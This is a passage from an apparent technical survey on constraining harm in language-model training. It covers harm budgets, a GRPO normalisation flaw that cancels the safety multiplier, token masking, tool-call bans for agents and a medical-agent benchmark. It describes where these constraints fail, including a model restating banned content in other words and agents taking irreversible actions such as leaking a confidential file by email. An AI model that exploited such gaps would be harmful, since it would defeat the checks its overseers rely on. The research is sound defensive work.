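| Budgets, calibrated scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The calibration used labels from the same judge as the evaluation, but a curve fitted to another judge's labels worked nearly as well in a related comparison. Meeting a budget on training prompts still doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it on new ones. On a benchmark of unfamiliar image attacks, the calibrated model gave harmful answers 12.8% of the time, above its 10% budget, compared with 28.9% for the model without a budget. Calibration also doesn't change the ranking, so it can't help with a kind of harm that the scorer doesn't recognise.

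The training algorithm can cancel the multiplier's effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for language models, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose two answers have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and the reward is 1 − (1 + λ) times the score, where λ is the multiplier. With λ = 0 the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, and with λ = 4 they are 0 and −1. GRPO converts both pairs to +1 and −1, so the multiplier has no effect. In Han's runs with this flaw, the multiplier rose above 3 and harm was no lower than without a budget.

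*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) analyses the general case, in which changing one multiplier also alters the relative weights of the reward and the other constraints. To correct this, it normalises each quantity separately before applying the multipliers. Han's results in the table with budgets use this correction.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses disagreement between machine and human scores by controlling the CVaR of human-judged harm, without retraining the model.

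### Bans on tokens and tool calls

The direct counterpart of a safe action set is a list of permitted tokens, which a program can enforce by masking all others. Masking can guarantee that a word never appears, but harm usually lies in the meaning of a passage, and a model can express the same content in other words.

Masking token by token also distorts the choice between whole answers. Suppose a model starts with "The" 90% of the time and "A" 10% of the time. After "The," 99% of continuations use a forbidden token, and after "A" none do. If the program blocks the token only when it comes up, 90% of answers still start with "The" and continue in a way the model would almost never have chosen. If the permitted answers kept their original proportions, only about 8% would start with "The." To keep those proportions, the probability of the first token has to depend on what can follow it, which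 the soft value accounts for in an MDP.

A chatbot can nearly always stop or refuse, so most unfinished answers can still end harmlessly. An agent that uses tools is more like the braking car, because it can't recall an email or undo a payment. A ban on tool calls can therefore prevent more harm than a ban on words. It is also easier to check, since a program can inspect the name and arguments of a call before running it. But which calls are permitted must depend on what has already happened. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file or send an email, but not to send the email after reading the file.

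Many agents learn such distinctions from rewards instead. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains models to use tools safely over several steps. Another language model scores each complete attempt on a combined reward. This method handles cases that any list would miss, but it doesn't limit how often the agent may do harm.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) combines a cost constraint with a set of permitted actions defined by the environment. Its agents play a general practitioner who can examine, test, treat or refer a patient. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with constrained GRPO was safer than one trained with ordinary GRPO, but still missed 82.1% of the referrals it should have made. The safety multiplier was capped at 6 to keep training stable, which can leave a constraint unmet. The action set couldn't prevent the missed referrals because it has to permit treatment, which is often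 the right choice. In one case, an untrained model found an irregular rectal mass, diagnosed cancer and treated the patient locally. To prevent this with the action set, a designer would have to forbid local treatment once such evidence appears, and would need a reliable way to recognise that evidence.
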